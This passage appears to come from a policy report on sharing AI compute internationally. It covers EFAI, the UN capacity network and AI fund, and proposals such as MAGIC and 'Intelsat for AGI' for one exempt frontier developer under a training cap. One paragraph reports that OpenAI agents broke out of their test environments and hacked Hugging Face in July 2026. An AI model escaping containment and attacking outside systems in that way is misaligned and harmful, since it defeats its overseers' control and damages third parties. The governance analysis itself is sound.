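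The blueprint sets no limit on training, for the partnership or for anyone else. It commits the programme to responsible development and predicts that this will also attract researchers who distrust private companies. The hope is that competition for those researchers will push other developers to behave better. The programme would nevertheless include a few projects "training the largest and most secure models".

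Abecassis and colleagues argue that the investment would be worthwhile even if the partnership never reached the frontier, because members would still gain skilled people, datasets and computers. But they admit that only competitive models would solve the problem of dependency or weakness. Those other gains would not satisfy a government that joined to solve that problem.

### What governments did in 2026

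By December 2026, no group of governments had started a programme on the blueprint's scale. Governments had made smaller agreements, closer to what Liu (2026) recommends. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, she argues that middle powers should form trusted partnerships based on complementary strengths instead of pursuing an independence they cannot achieve.

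Canada and Germany have gone furthest outside an EU framework. In September they committed up to C$300 million to Bengio's non-profit LawZero (2026), which is trying to develop a fundamentally new form of advanced AI. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). At about 72 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the full amount is about US$215 million, less than a fifth of the blueprint's estimate for one leading training run in 2026. It could pay for much research into new methods, but not for a frontier model.

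The two countries are also supporting a private company. The Canadian developer Cohere agreed in September to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*, 2026). In October, Canada announced that it was buying a stake in Cohere (Digital Journal, *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty*, 2026). Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, calls the approach "sovereignty through partnership" (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships*, 2026). Abecassis and colleagues would probably classify Cohere as a national champion. They reject the strategy of backing national champions because separate national efforts duplicate costs. A merger between companies from two countries removes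 some of the duplication, but Cohere's owners, rather than a group of member states, will decide who gets its models.

The closest match to the blueprint is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, reports €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

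EFAI would receive 100 million GPU-hours a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report. That equals about 11,400 chips running all year, nearly half the number in JUPITER. If they were H100s working at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, a fifth of what xAI's Colossus could have performed in a 100-day run in 2025. At €3.20 an hour, the computing time would be worth €320 million a year, twice the annual private contribution. If it comes from existing public supercomputers, other researchers will lose that time.

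The laboratory plans to study new designs, such as models of the physical world. This suits its size better than competing with the largest language models. It can test a new design on a few thousand chips and publish the result. If the design works, companies with far larger clusters can use it as soon as they read the paper, but EFAI will need a much bigger machine, or a partner that has one, to use it at scale.

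## United Nations proposals for a capacity network and a global AI fund

Most countries have neither the supercomputers nor the AI companies that Canada, Germany and France can combine. In October 2023 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI to recommend how the world should govern the technology. Part of its work concerned countries with almost no compute, and it proposed a network of computing and training centres and a global fund for AI. Both would obtain compute for people who could not otherwise get it, without restricting anyone from training AI models elsewhere.

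### From the interim report to the final report

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the December 2023 interim report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, lists seven functions for international institutions. One is to help academics, social entrepreneurs and civil society get the compute, data and skilled people they need to build their own models. The body's members suggested a "distributed-CERN" networked across many states and regions. They estimated that institutions for joint research could be ready in 12 to 24 months, and those for monitoring and enforcement in 36. They did not yet recommend a particular institution.

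A "distributed" CERN would differ considerably from the original, whose members share an accelerator in one place. It would more closely resemble the computing grid that physicists use to analyse the accelerator's data, which links about 170 centres in some 40 countries. But those physicists work on the same few experiments, while each of the UN's users would bring a different project.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, with seven recommendations that included the network and the fund. The report states that none of the 100 largest clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. This figure comes from the TOP500 ranking, and the report calls it a proxy because most supercomputers have no AI chips. The report must also not be counting China as a developing country, since China's Sunway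 TaihuLight was still in the top 20 in 2024.

Most countries are nevertheless short of compute. When the Advisory Body surveyed experts on what holds poorer countries back, about 70 of them rated lack of compute second, just behind weak technological infrastructure.

### The capacity development network

The network would link UN-affiliated training and computing centres, ideally one or two in each region. Researchers and social entrepreneurs could use the centres' chips and data, with help from instructors, to apply AI to local public needs. The network would also train officials and send promising people to universities or companies on fellowships.

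The capacity network would broker access to computing power rather than buy chips. Centres would contribute time on their machines, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat would help users find it. The Advisory Body argued that much capacity is available because supercomputers are built for peak demand and can stand idle at other times. Older chips also remain useful for small jobs after their owners have bought better ones.

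The members acknowledged that different kinds of hardware do not work together easily and that urgent tasks such as weather forecasts must come first. A researcher in Malawi would therefore get computing time only when a centre had some to spare. The proposal sets no minimum number of hours for a centre to contribute, and it leaves the AI office to define how the network would be governed.

### The global fund for AI

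The fund would support the network and pay for resources that users could not otherwise get. Governments, companies and philanthropists could donate money, computing time, models or data. AI developers would qualify if their country lacked adequate computing capacity and the means to buy it. They could then train models on shared chips or fine-tune existing models by training them a little further on new data.

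The Advisory Body did not propose a sum, but it thought a "relatively modest fund" could provide enough shared compute to train small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language. Users would take turns on the machines and pay reasonable fees towards the running costs. The Advisory Body explicitly did not guarantee access to the kind of compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain.

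They overestimated the savings from buying chips. They knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million renting chips for a three-month training run, and claimed that owning the chips would have cost many times less. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $70 million rents about 10,600 chips for three months. Buying that many at $30,000 each would cost more than $300 million. Ownership saves money only if the chips stay busy for years afterwards, so it makes more sense for many small users sharing chips than for one company buying its own.

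Governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies would have seats on the fund's board. The Advisory Body wanted the fund to draw on the experience of CERN and of two health funds, Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

### The Global Digital Compact and the 2025 financing report

On 22 September 2024, three days after the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, world leaders at a UN summit adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. According to the Advisory Body's slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, governments committed to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On the proposed fund, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". At the same summit, Google's chief executive announced a $120 million company fund for AI education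 and training.

Guterres responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966). He suggested an initial commitment of $1–3 billion to help a first group of countries over two to four years.

The report divides countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have very little compute, unreliable electricity and few AI specialists. Tier 1 countries are running pilot projects, often with small machines in universities or government institutions, while tier 4 countries train their own large models. The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and include tier 1 where appropriate. Most recipients would probably be among the 92 countries classed as least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states.

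| | Network (2024) | Fund (2024) | Fund (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supplied | Time on the centres' machines | Shared chips for training and fine-tuning | A minimum capacity in each country, with cloud services |
| How users get it | Brokered access | Purchases and donations | Grants, plus a separate scheme for donated compute credits |
| Who is eligible | Researchers and social entrepreneurs short of compute | Developers from countries without capacity or the means to buy it | Mainly tier 0 countries, some in tier 1 |
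| Who pays | The centres and the global fund | Governments, companies, philanthropists and users | Governments and philanthropists, perhaps technology companies |
| Who governs | Left for the AI office to define | A board from government, business, philanthropy, civil society and the UN | A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including beneficiaries |

The 2025 version is narrower. A tier 2 country might have a national data centre but no chips that small companies can afford. A start-up there could have qualified under the Advisory Body's wording, but would now have to rely on investors, development loans or donated credits.

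Large donors would also have more influence. Smaller donors and civil society would give their views through an advisory group, but the steering committee would make the decisions. Independent technical panels would assess each investment, which should make it harder for a donor to direct money to its own companies.

Donated credits carry a similar risk. A cloud company's credits are normally valid only on its own machines, so a university that builds its software for those machines may have to start paying when the credits run out. The United Nations suggests that companies could provide services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and talent.

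#### How the fund would raise money

Voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropists would provide most of the fund's money. Large technology companies could also donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year from these donations would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate and $2 trillion at the higher rate, roughly the combined annual revenue of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

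The model for this idea is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. Passengers have to pay that charge, whereas a technology company could stop donating whenever its profits fell.

The fund could also issue bonds backed by donor countries' promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, which would let it spend the money immediately. Gavi nearly doubled its funding in its first five years this way. The method suits power lines and buildings, but AI chips last about four years, so donors would still be paying for them long after they were scrapped.

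The United Nations also suggests debt relief for countries that spend an equivalent amount on AI. This would need no new donations, although a country already failing to pay its debts would have no extra money to spend.

### What €1 billion would buy

The Centre for Future Generations' budget for a European developer works out at about €157,500 per superchip for three years, including buildings, electricity and staff. At that rate, €1 billion (about $1.15 billion, near the lower end of the UN's range) would buy roughly 6,300 superchips containing 12,700 AI chips, with the computing power of about 32,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the minimum for one of the EU's medium gigafactories when it opens, and less than 2% of what OpenAI was using in December 2025.

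The rate includes the cost of highly paid researchers whom the UN would not employ. Without that cost, €1 billion would buy about 7,400 superchips, but small sites in dozens of countries would probably cost more per chip to build and run.

The fund would also have to pay for training people, collecting data and writing national strategies. If it spent a third of its money on compute and divided that equally among the 92 countries, each country would receive about 0.36% of the fund for compute.

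| Size of fund | Superchips if all the money goes on compute | Superchips if a third does | Superchips per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5,500 | 1,800 | 20 |
| €1 billion | 6,300 | 2,100 | 23 |
| $3 billion | 16,600 | 5,500 | 60 |

The United Nations expects the minimum capacity to be of similar size in every country at first, which is close to giving each country an equal share. Under equal shares, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get as many chips as Ethiopia, with more than 120 million. A fund designed to help the most people would instead give Ethiopia more chips and offer Tuvalu time on a machine elsewhere.

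These amounts are tiny compared with private investment. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested $3 billion about every 32 hours. Even if the UN spent all of the €1 billion on one machine, training on it for 100 days would use about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a sixth of the example training run on xAI's Colossus.

The fund might also fall short of its target. The United Nations warns that several earlier announcements of money for AI capacity-building did not make clear where the money would come from. It mentions a $60 billion fund planned for Africa, which would leave out vulnerable countries on other continents even if it materialised. Voluntary funds can still raise large amounts. The Global Fund has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, nearly $3 billion a year. But the benefits of a few dozen AI chips are much harder to show to donors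 than the number of people treated for HIV.

### What a small share can do

Small allocations are much more useful for adapting models than for training them from scratch. Suppose a team in Malawi wants an open model with 8 billion weights to answer farmers' questions in Chichewa, and has collected 1 billion tokens of suitable text. By the same rule of thumb as before, one pass through the text takes:

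6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One of the fund's AI chips, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and would finish in 13 hours. The team would need many attempts with different data and settings, and a hundred would take 56 days on one chip, or 29 hours on the 46 chips in Malawi's share of the €1 billion fund. Small jobs often use chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of this speed, the 46 chips would finish in less than two weeks.

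A billion tokens is a lot for a language with few books and websites, so the team might run out of text before it ran out of computing time. This supports the UN's decision to spend the fund's money on data and skills as well as chips, even though splitting the money leaves fewer chips for each country.

Running the finished model for the public is harder. The 46 chips equal about 115 H100s, which could serve about 130,000 people at the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI, less than 1% of Malawi's population. The real number would be higher because a model with 8 billion weights needs far less compute per user than OpenAI's largest models. The share might be enough to serve the country's agricultural advisers, but using all of it to serve users would leave none for training new models.

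*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026), a United Nations University report, recommends a public strategy for compute that covers inference as well as development and fine-tuning. In the foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that an openly licensed system can still be inaccessible to people who lack the data, computing infrastructure and expertise to operate it.

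Fine-tuning also depends on other developers continuing to publish good models, because a country with 46 chips could not train one of similar quality. These developers are currently mainly Chinese.

### ICAIN and the use of existing machines

For adapting models, borrowing time on existing supercomputers may be better value than buying new chips. If Germany gave the network 1% of its JUPITER supercomputer, users would get the equivalent of 240 H100s all year, or 2.1 million GPU-hours. That is about twice Malawi's share of the €1 billion fund. Buying the same capacity at the Centre for Future Generations' rate would cost about €2.5 million a year.

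Fine-tuning suits borrowed machines because a program can save its progress, stop when the chips are needed for a weather forecast, and continue later. A service that answers farmers' questions cannot go offline for six hours. A network of supercomputers could therefore provide much of the training time, while the fund could pay for a smaller number of chips that are always available to users.

The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is a first attempt at such a network. Switzerland launched it in January 2024 with the technology institutes ETH Zurich and EPFL. Its first partners included Finland's LUMI supercomputing centre and Data Science Africa, a network of African researchers. The Advisory Body thought initiatives like ICAIN could help create the "initial critical mass" for its own larger plan.

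A network's usefulness depends less on its number of partners than on how many GPU-hours its users receive each year, how long they have to wait and whether they can get the same amount again for the next stage of a project. A network with a guaranteed share of time on two supercomputers would help researchers more than one with twenty centres that offered whatever time was left over.

Governments could also open existing programmes to more countries without creating a new institution. Researchers in Tunisia and Ukraine can already apply for time on some of the EU's supercomputers. Researchers in Malawi cannot, but the EU could let them apply by reserving a small share of its computing time.

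### The Global Dialogue and other developments in 2026

Several groups tried to put the fund on the agenda of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In January 2026, New York University's Center on International Cooperation proposed an AI Infrastructure Access Framework in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*. The framework would link regional centres, shared compute and multilingual data with a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. In May, a civil society submission from CCG and GNI (2026) asked the Dialogue to take the Global Fund forward and find suitable ways to finance it.

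The consultations showed why the fund appeals to governments. According to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*, a trade news report, participants made more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, including companies, academics and civil society, prioritized safety. A fund could help bring poorer countries into a process that many other participants want mainly for safety reasons.

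The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress to back up existing commitments (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026)).

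On the second day of the Global AI Dialogue, the UN launched an AI Resource Hub. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* describes 508 AI tools in use across many UN agencies. A hub can help a ministry find one of these tools, but the ministry would still need chips to run it.

The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. In the UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they list persistent divides in computing power among the main areas of agreement, and say that countries need capacity as well as access. The agreement on the problem is useful, but the summary does not oblige any government to provide funding.

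The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the next co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priority areas before the second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. By November the new co-chairs were planning the months ahead, according to the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The co-chairs could make the global AI fund more concrete by asking donors for specific amounts of money or GPU-hours.

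Signatories of the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from the UN climate conference COP31 in November 2026, similarly recognise that developing countries need computing capacity and finance to use AI for climate action. They also affirm that the pledge's objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations".

### An international agency and limits on training

The Advisory Body's terms of reference included considering a new international agency for AI. Its members decided against recommending one, concluding that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

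The Advisory Body did discuss what such an agency could learn from other institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives countries technical help with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they accept safeguards against its use in weapons. The Advisory Body saw limits to this comparison because weapons that use AI may not be expensive to build or difficult to hide. It noted that an early plan to pool nuclear fuel had failed, and considered CERN a better model for sharing resources. But it thought CERN was also an imperfect match because AI needs a more distributed approach than particle physics.

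In one paragraph of the final report, the members wrote that if the world eventually needs enforceable red lines for AI, a global mechanism might include "formal CERN-like commitments for pooling resources", with shared benefits "as part of the bargain". They did not propose a limit in FLOP or explain whether the shared resources would be subject to the same red lines. Elsewhere they suggested that a UN dialogue could debate a ban on developing uncontrollable AI systems, but they did not make access to the network or the fund depend on such a ban.

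The conditions in the 2025 financing report concern accountability, national ownership, human rights and evidence of results. The report does not link access to limits on training either, so a country could receive money from the fund without promising anything about the size of its training runs.

Adding such a promise would achieve little by itself. If Malawi used its 46 chips for a single year-long run, it would reach about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1/480 of the Colossus example, so it could agree to a limit on frontier training without giving anything up. The United States and China could break the limit, but neither needs help from the fund. The bargain would matter most to countries between these extremes, which might be able to build large clusters, but a fund for tiers 0 and 1 has nothing to offer them.

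The Advisory Body expected the case for an agency to change if uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems became a realistic prospect. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the debate that followed in New York. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An agreement to limit training would need American support, and a larger fund for poorer countries would not help to secure it.

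## Plans for one international body with sole permission to train the largest models

The UN's advisers suggested that pooled resources could be part of a bargain over limits on AI, but they did not set out the terms. Several researchers have drafted such bargains, in which countries agree on a training cap and set up one international body that may exceed it.

The caps in the two most detailed plans differ by a factor of 1,000. The plans also differ on whether the exempt developer should wait for better safety methods or first build a bigger lead.

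### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the first of these plans in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world permitted to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Hausenloy and colleagues think that testing finished models is too late, because a model may become dangerous during training. They want staff to watch each training run and stop it if dangerous abilities appear.

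Everyone except the international body would have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds a lower limit called the danger threshold. Between the two limits, a company could train a model only after convincing a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. Most AI development would fall below the danger threshold and continue as before.

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP was strict even in 2023. By the usual estimate, OpenAI had already used 20 times as much compute to train GPT-4. A run at the cap now costs about €890,000, since it takes about 280,000 hours on a B200 chip at 40% of its theoretical speed, at €3.20 an hour. Malawi could exceed the cap in a little over eight months with the 46 chips it might receive from a €1 billion UN fund.

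That makes the cap much harder to enforce. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Far more universities and companies can afford a €1 million training run.

The cap would also have to fall over time, as Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge, because developers keep getting the same ability from less compute. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 would need about 4 × 10²² three years later. A single B200 could perform that run in 14 months, so inspectors could not find it by looking for large data centres.

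#### Enforcement through clouds and chips

Member governments would order cloud companies to block any training run above the cap, and would check each other's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new monitoring inside each country, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs.

But if a customer split a training run between several cloud companies, each company would see only its own part. Google and Meta also train on their own machines, so they would be policing themselves. Governments would need a shared record of each model's training history and inspectors in the largest data centres.

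In the longer term, members would keep a directory of AI chips. They would stop exporting chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Existing export controls show how difficult this is. Epoch AI's median estimate is that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China. A thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

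#### What members would receive

MAGIC would begin with specialised AI for science, first producing discoveries similar to those of AlphaFold, Google's protein tool. Discoveries cost almost nothing to copy, so every member could have them. If MAGIC later built general-purpose models that it considered safe, members could use them and share the economic gains. Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for dividing those gains and no voting rules.

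MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with members. For example, a method for getting the abilities of a large model from a much smaller one might make AI easier to understand, but anyone who applied it to a large model would get a far more capable one. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate groups on machines with no internet connection, and could not take similar jobs after leaving. The facility would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, or spread over fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

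Miotti would also give MAGIC an emergency system for stopping training runs and withdrawing models. Governments would practise using it, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Under the plan's timetable, most major AI powers would have signed a treaty within a year of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but they did not.

### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, contains a draft treaty for a very different exempt developer. The plan is based on Intelsat, the US-led consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought describes the plan as tentative and probably wrong in its details.

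Forethought mainly wants a monopoly so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments. It expects AI to become good enough at AI research to improve itself very quickly. It thinks that even a pause of a few months could then be extremely valuable, but that a company with close competitors could not risk one.

To get a large enough lead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as any that would otherwise take place. This would bring AGI forward, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over the later stages. MAGIC would instead begin with models no more capable than existing ones.

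#### The threshold

Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to ensure that the model did not gain the ability to automate a meaningful part of AI research. An outside company could therefore still exceed the threshold with a model for, say, drug discovery.

A run of this size would cost about €890 million at the price assumed for MAGIC's cap. xAI's Colossus, as it was in March 2025, would need 145 days to complete it. If the top speed has kept doubling every nine months, the leading machine in December 2026 could finish in 29 days. Few organisations have such machines, so inspectors would have far fewer sites to watch, but outsiders could train models with 50 times the compute of GPT-4 without permission.

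#### Shares and costs

The nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to chipmaking (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to make it easier for China to join later.

| Shareholder | Share of equity |
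|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other members, including companies | 23% |

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would then pay $520 billion and the other eight founders $150 billion, or about $19 billion each on average. On the trend that Abecassis and colleagues extrapolate, a leading computing cluster would cost about $74 billion in 2030, of which the eight would together owe $11 billion.

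The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, but would own the results. Half its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

#### Members and countries in good standing

A country would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train above the threshold without permission, and had not attacked members, including by cyberattack. It would not have to join or pay. A country in good standing could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. The project would promise not to use AI to violate that country's sovereignty.

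Half of the 10% reserved for these countries would be divided equally among them, and half by population. If the project paid out $100 billion a year and 190 countries with a combined population of 8.2 billion qualified, Malawi would receive about $40 million a year, or less than $2 per person, while Tuvalu would receive about $26 million, or $2,600 per person. Neither country would receive anything until the project made a profit.

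Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment and have a say in decisions. Only members could buy H100s or better chips, which is a harsh condition for a poor country because the H100 is already several years old. A country that followed every rule but could not afford to invest would lose access to the chips that a UN fund might otherwise buy for it.

A country not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members. That threat would matter less to China than to most countries because China makes some of its own chips. If China holds about a tenth of the world's AI compute, a tenth of its chips could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in roughly six months.

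#### Why the United States might agree

The United States already leads in AI, so it would need a reason to accept partners. Forethought lists money, talented researchers and a secure supply of chips as possible reasons. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to close their markets to American AI.

Many of these threats seem unlikely today, as Forethought admits. It thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that whoever built it first could overpower everyone else. But the same belief would make the United States more reluctant to share. To address this, the United States would have to give up very little under the plan. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which it would have on its own.

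### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would reach a similar result more gradually, through four institutions:

- **Domestic regulation.** Developers would report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need permission to start.
- **An International AI Agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would monitor whether countries followed common safety rules.
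- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips.
- **A US-led allied partnership.** Governments and companies would jointly pay for frontier training runs.

The partnership would not be an exempt developer at first, because Belfield explicitly avoids banning private companies from training frontier models. If a pilot project went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Companies could join the partnership or build smaller models. The partnership could therefore become the only frontier developer even if no treaty capped training.

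Withholding new chips would take effect more slowly than a cap, because companies would keep the chips they already had. A company with 100,000 H100s could still perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The partnership would gain its monopoly only as its newer chips became much more powerful than the older ones.

Allies would access the models over a network, or licensed organisations in each country would receive the weights. Those organisations could also buy the partnership's chips after it had trained a model on them and moved to the next generation. Belfield expects a new generation every one or two years, so the second-hand chips would still be useful for running models.

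The United States would make the final decisions and host the computers, while allies could object or leave. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost but the United States gets first access. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, whereas the designers of MAGIC hope the United States and China will champion it together.

### A 20-year ban and a pool of frontier chips

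ControlAI, an advocacy group where Miotti works, would put the ban first. In the first phase of its plan, *A Narrow Path*, countries would pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. In the second phase, international institutions would keep rivalry between countries from causing the ban to collapse. Only then would researchers concentrate on the science needed to build transformative AI under human control.

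The plan includes a joint laboratory called GUARD. One reader of *A Narrow Path*'s online announcement described GUARD as a kind of Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that it sell shares and subscriptions. Another objected that monitoring large data centres would not stop people from discovering better training methods. ControlAI also wants to prohibit AIs that improve other AIs, but this could affect much ordinary software development.

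A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 would give an international organisation control of most frontier chips used to train and run models. The chips would be kept at a few remote sites, and the organisation would monitor everything the AI systems did in the outside world. Countries could initially use its models for approved purposes, and would later regain control of more of the chips. Quotas could reflect population and need.

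This would stop people from misusing stolen models, which a training cap would not do, because running a stolen model requires chips but no training run. However, it would be a far larger intervention than stopping a few training runs, because the organisation would have to take over machines that mostly belong to five American companies and that over a billion people rely on.

### What each plan gives outsiders

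Unlike CERN, none of these plans offers outside researchers time on the main machine. Outsiders would instead receive some combination of chips, finished models and money.

| Plan | Machine time | Chips | Models | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | None on the main machine, though an optional "compute bank" could serve outsiders | Members avoid export controls | Safe results first, general-purpose models later | Members share economic gains |
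| Intelsat for AGI | None | Members can buy H100s or better | Paid network access for members and countries in good standing | Profit shares for both groups |
| Belfield's partnership | None | Older chips for licensed organisations in member countries | Network access or weights for members | Returns for participating companies |
| Forum proposal | Quotas for running approved AI | Countries gradually regain control of some | Approved and monitored uses | No payments |

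Intelsat for AGI is the most generous plan for a country with few chips, because it would pay even countries that contribute nothing. Belfield's plan is better for a country that wants to adapt models without asking permission, because a licensed organisation could hold the weights itself. Only participating allies would have that option, and they would have to accept monitoring to prevent copying and dangerous changes to the model.

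### Whether the exemption defeats the cap

Some supporters of a training cap oppose any exemption. Their argument has four steps:

1. The world needs a cap because nobody knows how to train a model above it and keep it under control.
2. The danger comes from the model, whoever trains it.
3. A run above the cap by an international body is therefore as dangerous as the same run by a company.
4. A cap that allows such a run fails to prevent the disaster that justified it.

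Choosing the level of the cap raises the same difficulty. If models slightly above the cap are clearly safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own projects. If the cap is high enough that models above it are dangerous, MAGIC should not exceed it either. Opponents of exemptions also think a rule for everyone is easier to defend in public than one that depends on people trusting a particular laboratory.

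*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti also prioritizes prohibition, three years after proposing MAGIC.

#### Does it matter who trains the model?

The second step is only partly true. Better security makes theft less likely, and a developer without competitors can spend more time on testing. One developer would also carry out fewer dangerous training runs than several.

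If each run above the cap had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, four companies each doing two runs a year would do 40 runs in five years, with a 33% chance of at least one disaster. An international body doing one run a year would do five runs in that time, with a 4.9% chance, or 2.5% if its precautions halved the danger of each run. A ban that everyone obeyed would reduce the risk from these runs to zero.

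But this calculation assumes that the risk from each training run is independent. If every known training method fails once a model is capable enough, the first such model will escape control, whether developers train one or 40. An exemption is therefore much easier to justify if the danger comes from accidents and haste than if it comes from a basic gap in scientific knowledge. MAGIC's designers worry about such a gap, since they stress that nobody understands how current models work internally.

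#### Expanding only after showing safety

In answer to the first step of the argument, Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC start with models as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. It would slowly build more capable models only if it succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. By the time MAGIC trained a more capable model, somebody would know how to do so safely, so the original reason for stopping such training would no longer apply.

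The condition depends on reliable proof that a model is safe. Miotti points to nuclear regulation, which sets a numerical limit on the extra cancer risk for people who live near a reactor, but admits that AI experts do not yet know how to demonstrate that a powerful model is safe. MAGIC's researchers and world leaders would judge the evidence together, and both would have reasons to approve the next model. The researchers would have spent years preparing for it, and the leaders would want the medicines and economic growth expected from it. An independent panel with no stake in the result would be a better judge.

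The case for an exempt developer also depends on whether researchers can find the proof by studying models below the cap. If they can, countries could keep one cap for everyone and raise it when the proof arrived, so they would not need an exempt developer yet. Otherwise, MAGIC would have to build dangerous models to learn how to make them safe. Its designers reduce this problem by starting with abilities that existing models already have. GPT-4 was above their cap, but millions of people had used it without losing control of it. This approach does not help with the first model that goes well beyond existing ones.

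The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a compromise in its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. A joint international laboratory would be allowed to develop AI with very high risks, but nobody, including the laboratory, would be allowed to develop AI with extreme risks until sufficient safety measures existed. Governments would have to agree on the difference between "very high" and "extreme" before anyone had built either kind of system.

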